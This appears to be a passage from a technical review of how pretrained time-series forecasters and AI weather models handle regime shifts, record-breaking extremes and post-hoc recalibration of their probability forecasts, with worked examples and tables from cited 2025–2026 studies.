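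Many pretrained forecasters have some built-in protection against a change in level or spread, because they rescale each input window $x$. They subtract its mean $m(x)$, divide by its standard deviation $s(x)$, apply the network $g$, and reverse the rescaling:

$$f(x)=s(x)\,g\!\left(\frac{x-m(x)}{s(x)}\right)+m(x)$$

Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, use this to prove that $f(ax+b)=a\,f(x)+b$ for any $a>0$ and any $b$. Multiplying a window by $a$ and adding $b$ changes its mean to $a\,m(x)+b$ and its standard deviation to $a\,s(x)$. The rescaled window is then

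$$\frac{ax+b-a\,m(x)-b}{a\,s(x)}=\frac{x-m(x)}{s(x)}$$

This is the same as before, so the network's output $g$ is also the same. Reversing the rescaling gives

$$f(ax+b)=a\,s(x)\,g+a\,m(x)+b=a\,f(x)+b$$

Bishi and colleagues checked the result on released models. When they doubled the values in a real window, Chronos-2's forecasts exactly doubled. Adding 1,000 to the values changed the error by less than 1%, which they attribute to rounding. TimesFM normalises slightly differently but has the same property.

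The proof also applies to each predicted quantile. An interval from $L$ to $U$ becomes one from $aL+b$ to $aU+b$, which contains $ay+b$ exactly when the old interval contained $y$. So if gas prices settle at five times their old level, with swings five times as large, the model's coverage stays the same, even if its training data included no such prices. This holds only once the whole window comes from the new regime.

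While the window contains both regimes, normalisation can make the interval too wide or too narrow. Suppose a crude forecaster always predicts a Gaussian with the mean and standard deviation of its window, and a series with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 jumps to a mean of 10.

| Share of window after the jump | 90% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −4.2 to 6.2 | under 0.1% |
| 25% | −4.8 to 9.8 | 42% |
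| 50% | −3.4 to 13.4 | over 99.9% |
| 100% | 8.4 to 11.6 | 90% |

With a 512-step window, coverage is still only 42% after 128 steps. It then overshoots because the jump inflates the window's standard deviation. A trained network should do better, since the jump is visible in the rescaled window and similar jumps probably occur in its training data.

Normalisation can't correct for a change in dynamics, such as spikes that take weeks to fade instead of hours, because the change alters the shape of the series and not just its level or scale. It also can't help if the break comes after the model has issued its forecast, because the window is still $x$ and the forecast still $f(x)$, but the outcome is now $ay+b$. If the standard deviation triples, coverage falls to 42%, as in the earlier example without normalisation.

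### The size of a shift and the harm it does

People who monitor forecasting models often measure how far new data differ from old data and treat a larger distance as a greater risk. Bishi and colleagues tested this assumption with Chronos-2 and TimesFM on three traffic datasets. They compared weekdays with weekends, peak with off-peak hours, and one set of road sensors with another. They measured distance mainly with Wasserstein-1, the average gap between the quantiles of two sets of readings.

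In San Diego, where the data are vehicle counts, the smallest shift did the most harm.

| Shift | Distance (vehicles per 15 minutes) | Change in Chronos-2's error | Change in TimesFM's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays to weekends | 55 | +29% | +8% |
| Other sensors | 93 | −26% | −26% |
| Peak to off-peak | 142 | −34% | −35% |

Across all nine shifts, the correlation between distance and change in error was −0.47. With so few shifts this isn't statistically significant, but it doesn't support the idea that larger shifts do more harm. Bishi and colleagues attribute the result to the distance mostly measuring changes in level, which the models remove. They note that another study found a correlation above 0.60 across separate datasets, so the distance may still be useful for comparing different kinds of data.

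The falls in error are less reassuring than they appear, because there are fewer vehicles off-peak and errors counted in vehicles therefore tend to be smaller. As a percentage of traffic, Chronos-2's error in San Diego rose by 63% off-peak. Bishi and colleagues also measured how much accuracy the models lost relative to a simple historical average. The correlation between this loss and distance was close to zero, although San Diego weekends were still the worst case.

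Most of the weekend problem came from Saturdays, when Chronos-2's error was 67% higher than on weekdays, compared with 2% higher on Sundays. The length of the input may be part of the reason. A window of 512 quarter-hours covers a little over five days, so the input for a forecast made at midday on Saturday begins early on Monday. It includes no earlier Saturday, and rescaling the window cannot add the missing daily pattern. A forecast made on Sunday can use data from the day before.

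Training on weekends did help a specialised traffic network. With equal amounts of training data, its weekend error was 15.4 vehicles when the data included weekends and 29.3 when it didn't. The frozen Chronos-2 had an error of 26.1.

Weekends recur predictably, so this is a milder test than an unannounced break. It also measures only point error. A 29% increase in error would not reduce coverage if the intervals widened to match, and the study doesn't report whether they did.

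### When the inputs are wrong

In *TS-Fault*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) damaged the inputs of 21 forecasting models and compared the models' squared errors on damaged and clean inputs. The datasets covered electricity, transformer measurements and weather. Some faults resembled a brief sensor spike or a disturbed relationship between series. Others changed the input's trend, seasonality and volatility while deleting readings around the change, or spread a sensor fault from one series to others.

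Brief spikes and disturbed relationships raised the typical error by at most 18% for any model. The other two faults were far more damaging, and the three pretrained forecasters had the largest average errors.

| Model | Squared error, clean | Squared error, faulty inputs |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 0.52 | 163 |
| Chronos | 0.61 | 166 |
| Moirai | 0.68 | 153 |
| Repeat the last value | 1.24 | 130 |
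| N-BEATS | 0.45 | 22 |
| LSTM | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Zhao and colleagues describe pretrained models as strong but fragile. "Strong" best fits TimesFM, which had the second-lowest squared error on clean data, while Chronos and Moirai ranked 11th and 13th. How fragile the models appear depends on how the increase in error is summarized. By the median percentage increase, the three ranked 10th, 17th and 18th out of 21, and a transformer trained on each dataset ranked last.

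The design matters even more for regime shifts, because Zhao and colleagues altered only the inputs and kept the true future unchanged, so any apparent new regime was false. A model that quickly follows its recent input does badly in such a test. For example, if a model normalises its input, a fault that adds 100 to every value in the window adds exactly 100 to the forecast. The LSTM barely reacted to the faults, which helped it in this test but would hurt it if the change were real, as with the LSTM that was slow to follow gas prices in 2021.

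The benchmark thus measures one half of the earlier trade-off, the error caused by mistaking a fault for a new regime. Measuring the error caused by missing a real one would require a test in which the future changes as well. Zhao and colleagues also scored only point forecasts, so the results wouldn't show whether a pretrained model widened its intervals when its input looked strange.

### Test data that the models may have seen

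All these tests use historical data, which a pretrained model may have seen in training. If it has, its errors may be smaller than they would be on new data, and its narrow intervals may look justified. According to Bishi and colleagues, two of their three traffic datasets appear unchanged in the training collection released with Moirai, while the training collections for Chronos-2 and TimesFM are not public. They argue that comparing weekdays with weekends within one dataset reduces the problem, because a model trained on that dataset would have seen both. The shop sales data in the tests by Adler and colleagues were also in the training data of Moirai 2.0 and YingLong.

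Live benchmarks avoid this by collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gathers public data on weather, rivers, finance, web traffic and other subjects, and scores each model only on values released after it joined. It reports results for eight pretrained models and four classical methods on ten datasets over one month in mid-2026. A model's rank is its average position among the 12, so lower is better.

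| Model | Rank by squared error | Rank by CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Moirai 2.0 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| Toto 1.0 | 10.7 | 3.0 |
| Sundial | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| TiRex | 4.0 | 7.1 |
| Chronos-2 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| ARIMA | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 3.3 | 9.2 |

In live use, TimesFM had the best point forecasts but ranked below ARIMA on the CRPS. Chronos-2 had ranked first on the CRPS in three static benchmarks, with TiRex and TimesFM close behind. Wen and colleagues conclude that rankings from static benchmarks don't hold in live use, and they attribute much of the difference to changing data.

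That conclusion is premature. Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM and TabPFN-TS each ranked first at times in weekly rankings on the same score, which is hard to reconcile with three of them ranking low in the monthly table. The static benchmarks also use different datasets, so the change in ranking may not be due to changing conditions or leaked test data.

The CRPS is also a poor test for overconfidence, as the earlier simulation showed. Sundial ranks third in the live table even though its intervals were far too narrow in the 14-model study. Wen and colleagues do not report coverage. They list two other live benchmarks: Impermanent, which also uses the CRPS, and TS-Arena, which scores only point forecasts. A live test could measure coverage after real breaks if it ran for long enough and published its intervals. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the Potomac River's flow fell rapidly just after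 the forecasts were made, and all the highlighted forecasts stayed too high.

### Is a universal forecaster a category error?

A more basic objection to universal forecasters is that time series from different fields share little more than a format. A language model can apply what it learns from one topic to another because texts on both share a language. Glucose readings and electricity prices are both ordered lists of numbers, but the processes behind them have little in common. On this view, training on both can teach a model only generic patterns, such as smoothness, persistence and seasonality, and its forecasts will fail when a break disrupts those patterns.

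Another part of the objection is that many breaks are caused by events outside the series. Past gas prices contain no sign that a supplier is about to cut deliveries, so training on more series, using a larger network or changing the training loss can't help a model anticipate such a break.

If so, average accuracy on new datasets is the wrong test, and a better one is time to recovery, which is how long a forecaster takes to become reliable again after a break. For a nominal level $1-\alpha$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, it can be defined as

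$$T=\min\{k\ge 1:\ C_j\ge 1-\alpha-\varepsilon\ \text{ for all } j\ge k\}$$

where $C_j$ is the coverage $j$ steps after the break. A single series has only a hit or a miss at each step, so estimating $C_j$ requires many comparable breaks.

Suppose a forecaster sets the width of its 90% Gaussian interval from the standard deviation over its window, and the standard deviation of the data then triples. Coverage returns to 85% only when about 74% of the window comes from the new regime, which takes 74 steps with a 100-step window and about 377 with a 512-step window. None of the studies above measures this recovery time for pretrained forecasters, although it would show how much faster they react than this simple rule.

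Different series do have some useful features in common. Adler and colleagues chose glucose and heart rate because they differ from the human activity and natural cycles that dominate the training data, and the pretrained models were still fairly well calibrated on both. On live data, most pretrained models did better than the classical methods. General patterns learned in pretraining may often be enough for good forecasts.

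The argument about outside causes is sound, but it applies equally to ARIMA or any other model that uses only past values. It is a reason to give forecasters more information rather than to avoid pretraining. For example, in the traffic study, Bishi and colleagues used the date to choose between models, with Chronos-2 on weekdays and the historical average at weekends. This reduced the weekend error in San Diego from Chronos-2's 26.1 vehicles to 21.6.

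A fair comparison of recovery times would also report interval width and the response to one-off shocks. A forecaster with extremely wide intervals would appear to recover immediately because its coverage would never fall. One that adapts after a single strange reading would recover quickly from real breaks, but it would react just as strongly to the false ones in Zhao and colleagues' test.

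## Does training on whole distributions cure the problem?

Forecasts of record-breaking weather come closest to testing whether training on whole distributions prevents overconfidence. Deterministic AI weather models give one value for each place and time, while probabilistic ones give many possible values. Both kinds learn from much the same archive, and researchers have tested both on temperatures and winds beyond any in that archive for the same place and month.

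### One average future or many possible ones

The archive is ERA5, which combines past observations with a physics-based model to reconstruct the state of the global atmosphere. A network learns to predict the state about 6 to 24 hours ahead, and feeding each prediction back as input extends the forecast to ten days or more.

Deterministic models such as GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi are trained to minimise squared or absolute error, which pushes their forecasts towards the mean or median of the possible outcomes. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, with winds of 30 metres per second in the town it hits and 10 in the other. The best forecast under squared error is 20 for both towns, a speed neither will have. Averaging over the possible positions of a storm or heatwave in this way lowers its predicted peak.

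Some probabilistic models train on the CRPS instead. The network receives random noise along with the state of the atmosphere, and produces several different forecasts. The loss is their average distance from the outcome minus half the average distance between two of them, so the second term rewards spread. If all the forecasts for one town are 20, the loss is 10 whether the outcome is 30 or 10. If half are 30 and half are 10, the average distance to the outcome is still 10, but the second term subtracts about 5, which leaves a loss of about 5. The network therefore gets a lower loss by forecasting both possibilities than by forecasting their average. Google's WeatherNext 2 and a model called U-Cast are trained this way. GenCast, from Google DeepMind, and ArchesWeatherGen use diffusion or flow matching, like the pretrained forecasters that produce sampled paths.

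The physics-based forecasts usually used for comparison come from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The Centre runs an ensemble of 50 simulations with slightly different starting conditions, as well as a single high-resolution simulation called HRES.

### Deterministic models on record days

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared the physics-based model HRES with the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. They defined a record as a value beyond the 1979–2017 extreme for the same grid cell and calendar month. In 2020, land areas outside Antarctica had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though many were set in neighbouring cells during the same event.

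Most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES over all days. On record days, HRES had smaller errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made). The AI models forecast too few records, and the more a record was exceeded, the more they underestimated how extreme the weather would be. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as an implicit cap on forecasts near the most extreme values in the training data. They expected probabilistic models to have similar difficulty because they learn from the same data.

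### The forecaster's dilemma

Selecting the days that turned out extreme makes even a perfect forecast look bad. Suppose the correct distribution for a day's temperature is a Gaussian with mean 38°C and standard deviation 2°C, and the record is 40°C. The temperature has a 16% chance of breaking the record, and it averages 41.05°C on the days when it does. The mean forecast of 38°C is therefore about 3 degrees too low on record days, although it has no bias over all days.

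The shortfall also grows with the margin above the record. It averages 4.7 degrees on days at least 2 degrees above the record and 6.6 degrees on days at least 4 degrees above. The growth is almost linear, like the pattern Zhang and colleagues found, but this forecast has no cap. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond the record* that, in general, selecting more extreme outcomes never reduces the shortfall if the information behind the forecast is held fixed.

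A forecaster can exploit such a test by exaggerating. The table compares the correct distribution with one shifted up by 3 degrees. The last column gives the CRPS computed only over the range above the record.

| Forecast | Typical error of the mean, all days | Typical error of the mean, record days | CRPS above the record, all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, mean 38 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 0.15 |
| Exaggerated, mean 41 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.59 |

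Lerch and colleagues named this problem the forecaster's dilemma in 2017. If users judge forecasters only on the disasters that happened, a forecaster's best strategy is to predict disaster every day.

Zhang and colleagues knew of the problem and added other tests. One used only cases where both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast had forecast a record, and HRES still did better. The dilemma alone doesn't explain HRES's lead. If HRES were a random draw from the correct distribution in the example, it would also average 38 degrees on record days, and its randomness would raise its typical error from 3.2 to 3.8. HRES must therefore have had some other advantage, such as better information, a tendency to forecast too many extremes, or more favourable comparison data.

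The choice of comparison data strongly affected the temperature results. Following common practice, Zhang and colleagues judged the AI models against ERA5 but judged HRES against the European centre's own analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison on a coarser grid, judging all models against each dataset in turn. The table shows typical errors in forecasts made two days ahead for the 2020 records found in ERA5, in degrees for heat and metres per second for wind.

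| Model | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against the centre's analysis | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against the centre's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

The model with the smallest error for heat depends on which dataset is used as the truth. HRES has the smallest error for wind against both datasets, so the wind results are stronger evidence of a weakness in the AI models.

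### Fairer scores

A fair test fixes the threshold in advance and scores every day, including days without a new record. One such test is the CRPS above the record, which replaces every forecast value and outcome below the record with the record itself, then computes the ordinary CRPS. When no new record occurs, any probability the forecast placed above the record worsens the score, so the test penalizes false alarms as well as misses.

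Choosing a score is harder for deterministic forecasts. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, tested HRES against Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and a newer model, Aurora, on the records of 2022. HRES missed 47% of heat records, and 65% of the records it forecast were false alarms. Aurora missed 73%, but only 29% of its forecast records were false alarms. HRES generally scored better than the AI models when only observed records counted. At longer lead times, it scored worse than all three on a squared error that emphasises values beyond the record. That score isn't neutral either, because it penalises a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size.

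Another approach is to convert each model's point forecasts into distributions using the same statistical method, then compare the distributions. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) finds that, after this conversion, GraphCast and FuXi were more informative about extremes than HRES in most settings. The conversion uses the test data, so the result shows how much information the forecasts contain, not how well a forecaster could have used it at the time.

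### Removing the strongest storms from training

A controlled experiment gives better evidence about extrapolation than comparisons with HRES. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes retraining FourCastNet, a deterministic model, without strong tropical cyclones. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. The researchers removed every training sample with air pressure below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics, which excluded roughly Category 3–5 cyclones and a quarter of the data. For a control version, they removed the same amount of data but kept all the strong cyclones. They trained five networks for each version, starting from different random points.

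They then tested the networks on 20 cyclones from 2018–2023 with pressures below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5. The control version did about as well as one trained on all the data. Forecasts from the network trained without strong cyclones barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When a forecast began after a cyclone had already passed the 988-hectopascal threshold, this network predicted it would weaken. All versions were about equally accurate on ordinary global weather, so this failure did not show up in average scores.

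The ensemble gave no warning either. Sun and colleagues made 5,100 forecasts with the version trained without strong cyclones, using different networks and starting conditions, and none reached the lowest observed pressures. The forecasts may have varied too little partly because the differences in starting conditions were scaled down to a tenth. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) show that very small differences grow much more slowly in typical AI models, both deterministic and generative, than in physics-based ones, while larger differences grow at similar rates. But the networks also agreed because they had all learned from data without strong cyclones.

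The networks did better when Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data for only one ocean basin. The networks could then forecast some Category 5 cyclones in that basin, apparently by using what they had learned from the others. Low-pressure storms outside the tropics stayed in the data throughout but didn't help, probably because they form and grow by different mechanisms.

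The 2024 rainfall in Dubai fits the same explanation. According to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a follow-up study found that GraphCast and AIFS, the European centre's AI model, forecast the event up to eight days ahead, although the rainfall was about twice the regional maximum in the training data. The study calls this "translocation", meaning that the event was new to Dubai but similar ones had occurred elsewhere.

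A model can also get the frequency of extremes wrong when the underlying process has not changed. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, trained a deterministic network on 100 years of simulated weather in a constant climate, then used it to generate 50,000 summers. It produced the wrong frequency even for heatwaves that should occur about once a decade. The network still helped identify which physics-based simulations were heading towards a heatwave.

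### Probabilistic models on the records of 2022

Two studies from October 2026 tested probabilistic AI models directly. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (an operational version of GenCast) with the European ensemble. It evaluated forecasts of land temperature throughout 2022, from 12 hours to five days ahead, on a grid with cells about 28 kilometres wide at the equator. It counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for the same cell, month and hour, and it checked the forecasts against the European centre's analysis.

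They also included a version of the European ensemble with a standard statistical correction for bias and spread, because weather services rarely issue raw output. The table shows improvements over the uncorrected ensemble for forecasts made three days ahead. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

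| | European ensemble | Corrected ensemble | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in CRPS, all temperatures | – | 14% | 17% | 25% |
| Improvement in Brier score, heat records | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Observed records relative to forecast probability | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Records above every forecast in the ensemble, all lead times | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

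The third row measures tail calibration, and its ideal value is 1. Heat records occurred 48% more often than the physics-based European ensemble predicted, so that ensemble was overconfident. Both AI models were close to the ideal, and they also gave reliable probabilities for how far temperatures would exceed the threshold. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than all 50 of the European ensemble's forecasts, both 36 hours and 12 hours ahead, while the AI models gave substantial probability to values near the outcome.

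The last row is harder to interpret because it covers only days when records were broken. The corrected ensemble matched the AI models on this measure partly because it overpredicted records, which occurred only 72% as often as its forecasts implied. The AI ensembles were also slightly larger, with 56 and 64 forecasts, which made it easier for at least one forecast to reach the outcome.

Van Velthoven and colleagues covered more models, longer lead times and other kinds of weather, but used a coarser grid. They tested WeatherNext 2, U-Cast, ArchesWeatherGen and a small version of GenCast at 2, 5, 7 and 10 days ahead, also over land in 2022. They defined records as the monthly extremes from 1979 to 2021 and used ERA5 as their main reference.

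All four AI models beat the European ensemble on heat and cold records at every lead time. Two days ahead, their CRPS beyond the record was 18% to 34% better for heat and 34% to 41% better for cold. Ten days ahead, it was 2% to 10% better for heat and 9% to 17% better for cold. For wind records two days ahead, three models were 16% to 19% better, but the small GenCast was 29% worse.

The study also raised the threshold above the old record, measured in local year-to-year standard deviations of monthly extremes. At two standard deviations above the record, the AI models' advantage for heat two days ahead grew to between 55% and 62%. This is weak evidence of skill at forecasting such heat, because only 28 cases passed that threshold, many perhaps from the same events. The European ensemble gave such heat 8.3 times the probability its observed frequency justified, so the AI models gained mainly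 from fewer false alarms. The AI models weren't well calibrated either. Two gave about two thirds of the correct probability, and the other two gave more than twice the correct probability.

Wessel and colleagues found that the European ensemble underestimated the frequency of heat records, whereas here it overestimated the most extreme ones. The difference probably reflects the choice of reference dataset as well as the threshold. In their data, ERA5 had 622,799 heat records in 2022 and the centre's analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. When judged against ERA5, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen lost most of their advantage on extremes, and their spread became too small for their errors. An earlier GenCast, trained only on ERA5, did well against ERA5 but badly against the centre's analysis. A model can therefore be well calibrated against one reference dataset and overconfident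 against another.

Weather stations provide a more independent check, although both datasets use their readings. Across 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for heat records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and WeatherGen improved it by 7% and 16%. But 50% to 52% of station records exceeded every AI forecast, compared with 62% to 63% for the European ensemble. Some of these misses are unavoidable because a grid cell averages over places with different temperatures.

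For heat, these results contradict the prediction that probabilistic models would do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking events. They don't show that such models can extrapolate to events unlike anything in their training data. Neither study retrained a probabilistic model on data with the extremes removed, as Sun and colleagues did with a deterministic one, and neither tested forecasts of rainfall or cyclone intensity.

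### From record weather to new regimes

A record can occur without any change in the process that produces it. The physical laws that produced the 2022 heatwaves also produced the weather in the training data, and a global weather model can learn about heat in one place from heat in another. It also starts each forecast from a fresh estimate of the whole atmosphere, in which a developing heatwave is often visible days ahead. By contrast, a model of European gas prices had no earlier examples from other continents of Gazprom cutting deliveries, and past prices didn't reveal the company's decision to cut them.

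The climate is changing, as 2020's record temperatures suggest, with five times as many heat records as cold ones. But much of the change is gradual, and each day's starting conditions already include it. Warming is therefore a much easier test than an abrupt break whose cause lies outside the data.

Distributional training may help little in that harder case, as the gas shock shows. All three neural networks in that study learned quantiles, but without a penalty for low coverage, two of them fell far short of their stated coverage. Training on a distribution lets a model express uncertainty, but the model still learns how much to express from past data.

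The forecaster's dilemma applies to regime shifts because researchers often choose a test period after seeing that something dramatic happened. In the temperature example, the correct 90% interval, 34.7 to 41.3 degrees, covers 90% of all days but only 68% of record days and none of the days above 42 degrees. The influenza forecasts' 29% coverage in their worst week likewise exaggerates how badly they did, since that week could be identified as the worst only in hindsight.

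Picking the test days in hindsight can't explain a failure that continues after the change is visible. Gas prices swung widely for months, and over the same days the linear volatility model came much closer to its stated coverage than the LSTM did. A fair test of forecasts at breaks would use days selected by a rule that relies only on information available when the forecast was made, such as "the 30 days after volatility doubles". It would also include false alarms, when conditions soon returned to normal.

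## Can a trained model's probabilities be corrected afterwards?

Many models trained to predict whole distributions are still overconfident, and retraining a large one is expensive. Recalibration leaves the model unchanged and corrects its probabilities using a record of past forecasts and outcomes. This works well when a model keeps making the same kind of error, but it can't correct an error that the record doesn't contain.

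### Relabelling the quantiles

Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's electricity price as a Gaussian with mean 80 euros and standard deviation 10, so its 90% quantile is 92.8 euros. Over several hundred earlier forecasts, only 80% of outcomes fell below the stated 90% quantile. The forecaster can therefore relabel 92.8 euros as the 80% quantile. To issue a true 90% quantile, the forecaster finds which of the model's quantiles 90% of past outcomes fell below. If the errors are Gaussian and the model merely understates their spread, this is the model's 97.5% quantile, or 99.5 euros.

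In general, let $r(t)$ be the share of past outcomes below the model's $t$-quantile $\hat q(t)$. The corrected quantile at level $\tau$ is

$$\tilde q(\tau)=\hat q\big(g(\tau)\big),\qquad g=r^{-1}$$

The map $g$ never decreases, so the corrected quantiles stay in the right order. Every forecast gets the same map, whatever its inputs.

Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, adapt this idea from classification, where forecasters had long corrected the probabilities of yes-or-no outcomes. For each past forecast $F_i$ with outcome $y_i$, they compute the level $u_i=F_i(y_i)$ at which the outcome fell. A calibrated model's levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while an overconfident model has too many near the ends. The function $r$ is the cumulative distribution of these levels.

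The correction reduced the calibration error of a Bayesian neural network on all eight small regression datasets tested, and that of Bayesian linear regression on six. In a later test period, most grocery sales outcomes fell outside a network's 90% forecast intervals, while about 90% fell inside the corrected intervals. The method's guarantee requires enough independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Kuleshov and colleagues note that a corrected quantile can be worse than the original if data are scarce or the distribution shifts.

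### Three ways to fit the map

Isotonic regression, which Kuleshov and colleagues recommend, finds the non-decreasing function closest in squared error to the observed shares. It assumes nothing else about the function's shape, but the result can have flat steps. Isotonic regression can also rescale predicted variances, and *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (2023) shows that the steps then give many forecasts the same uncertainty, which makes ranking those forecasts by uncertainty arbitrary.

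Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two parameters:

$$r(\tau)=\sigma\!\left(a\log\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}+b\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

If $a$ is below 1, the curve pulls every level towards 50%, which corrects overconfidence. A non-zero $b$ moves all levels up or down, which corrects forecasts that are too high or too low.

The kernel version replaces the count of past levels below $\tau$ with a smoothed count:

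$$r(\tau)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma\big(100\,(\tau-u_i)\big)$$

The three methods give similar results at the levels used to fit them but can differ greatly beyond those levels. Suppose the price model is also wrong at the lower end, with 20% of outcomes below its 10% quantile, and the forecaster has fitted the maps only on levels from 10% to 90%. The isotonic map is constant beyond 90%, so it labels the model's 99% quantile as an 80% quantile. Platt scaling labels it as a 95% quantile, close to its true level of just under 94%.

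*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* reports the same pattern for four pretrained forecasters. When the recalibration maps were fitted only on quantile levels from 10% to 90%, the average error at the 99% quantile was 5.3 percentage points without recalibration, 10.6 with isotonic regression and 2.7 with Platt scaling. When the fit also included extreme levels, isotonic regression had the lowest error, at 1.7 points.

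### What a single map can repair

The same paper proves a theorem about the limits of any such map, in terms of the pooled, per-step and conditional errors introduced earlier for forecasts many steps ahead.

First, if the pooled coverage has no jumps, some map always reduces the pooled error to zero. As the stated level rises from 0% to 100%, the share of outcomes below the quantile also rises from 0% to 100%, so at some stated level that share is exactly 90%. The forecaster can issue the quantile at that level as the 90% quantile. Jumps occur when many outcomes have exactly the same value, such as zero solar power at night.

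Second, no map can reduce the average per-step error below half the horizon gap (the original per-step error minus the original pooled error). In the earlier example, with 95% of outcomes below the 90% quantile one step ahead and 85% two steps ahead, the gap is 0.05 and the limit is 0.025. A map that issues a higher quantile can correct the second step but leaves the first step's coverage at 95% or more, while a map that issues a lower quantile can correct the first step but leaves the second step's coverage at 85% or less. One step therefore keeps an error of at least 0.05, so the average is at least 0.025. The average can reach this limit only if one step's coverage changes while the other's stays the same. If both change equally, no map improves the average.

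The same argument applies beyond forecast steps to any groups in which coverage rises with the stated level, such as calm and turbulent days. If a model's intervals are too wide on calm days and too narrow on turbulent ones, a single recalibration map can't correct both.

Third, a map that removes the pooled error can make conditional calibration much worse. The proof uses a model that faces two situations, A and B, equally often and predicts a median of 0 in both. In one version, all outcomes in A are below 0 but only 10% of those in B are, so 55% of outcomes fall below the median overall. The conditional error is measured among forecasts with the same predicted value, which here means all of them, so it equals the pooled error of 0.05. The map can bring 55% down to 50% by issuing the model's 25% quantile, which is −1 in A and −0.5 in B, as the median. All outcomes in A are still below the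 new median and none in B are, so the pooled error is zero. But the medians in A and B now differ, so the conditional error is measured separately in each situation, and it is 0.50.

The increase from 0.05 to 0.50 overstates the harm to someone who always knew whether the situation was A or B. For that person, the median was already wrong by 0.50 in A and 0.40 in B, so the average error rose only from 0.45 to 0.50. The conditional error did not reflect most of this earlier error because the medians in A and B were equal.

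### Fitted on the past or on random windows

The paper tested recalibration on 14 pretrained forecasters and 42 dataset configurations. For each configuration, it fitted the map on 20% of the forecast windows and tested it on the rest. In the main trial the fitting windows came first in time, and in a second trial they were drawn at random. The table shows results for isotonic regression, and the other methods did about as well.

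| | Fitted on the earliest windows | Fitted on random windows |
|---|---|---|
| Change in pooled error | −37% | −67% |
| Change in per-step error | −19% | −35% |
| Change in conditional error | −15% | −24% |
| Model–dataset pairs with a lower per-step error | 62% | 80% |

The pooled error fell most, as expected from the theorem. In the main trial, the horizon gap grew by 24% because the map removed shared errors but left those that cancel between steps. Each predicted value stayed the same in the trials and only its label changed. For example, 92.8 euros became the 80% quantile. A lower error therefore means the labels became more accurate, but the model may still have no usable 90% quantile.

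Fitting the correction on past data left 63% of the pooled error, compared with 33% when it was fitted on random windows. Change over time probably explains much of this difference. Random windows come from the whole period, so they include the conditions during the test, which a forecaster could not have known in advance. The paper suggests the same explanation.

The difference between the two trials is an imprecise measure of how much change over time weakens the correction, though. Eleven of the 42 configurations had only one window per series and couldn't be split by time, so both trials held out random series for them, which shrinks the overall difference. If those 11 had errors of average size and improved by 67% in both trials, the other 31 improved by only about 26% when the map was fitted on past data.

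Other features of the design may exaggerate the harm. The map was fitted on the earliest fifth of the record and never updated, whereas a forecaster could refit it every week. That fifth may also cover only one season, and a map fitted on winter data can fail in summer without any regime shift. The trials didn't identify breaks or report coverage after them, so they measure the harm from an old map under a mixture of ordinary and unusual changes.

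A map fitted on past data removed 51% to 62% of the pooled errors of Chronos-T5, Sundial and TimesFM, the models with the largest errors. It removed only 9% to 24% for the better-calibrated Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models, although a map fitted on random windows removed 44% to 60%. Large, constant errors seem to carry over to later data, while the smaller errors of a good model depend more on the period.

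Recalibration worked well for Chronos-2's forecasts of daily traffic speeds in Seattle. The model's 90% intervals covered 77% of later outcomes, and a recalibration map fitted on the earliest windows raised this to 91%. The corrected intervals ran from the model's 2.1% quantile to its 97.5% quantile, instead of from 5% to 95%. The improvement shows that the model was overconfident in much the same way throughout the record, so it is not evidence that recalibration can handle a break.

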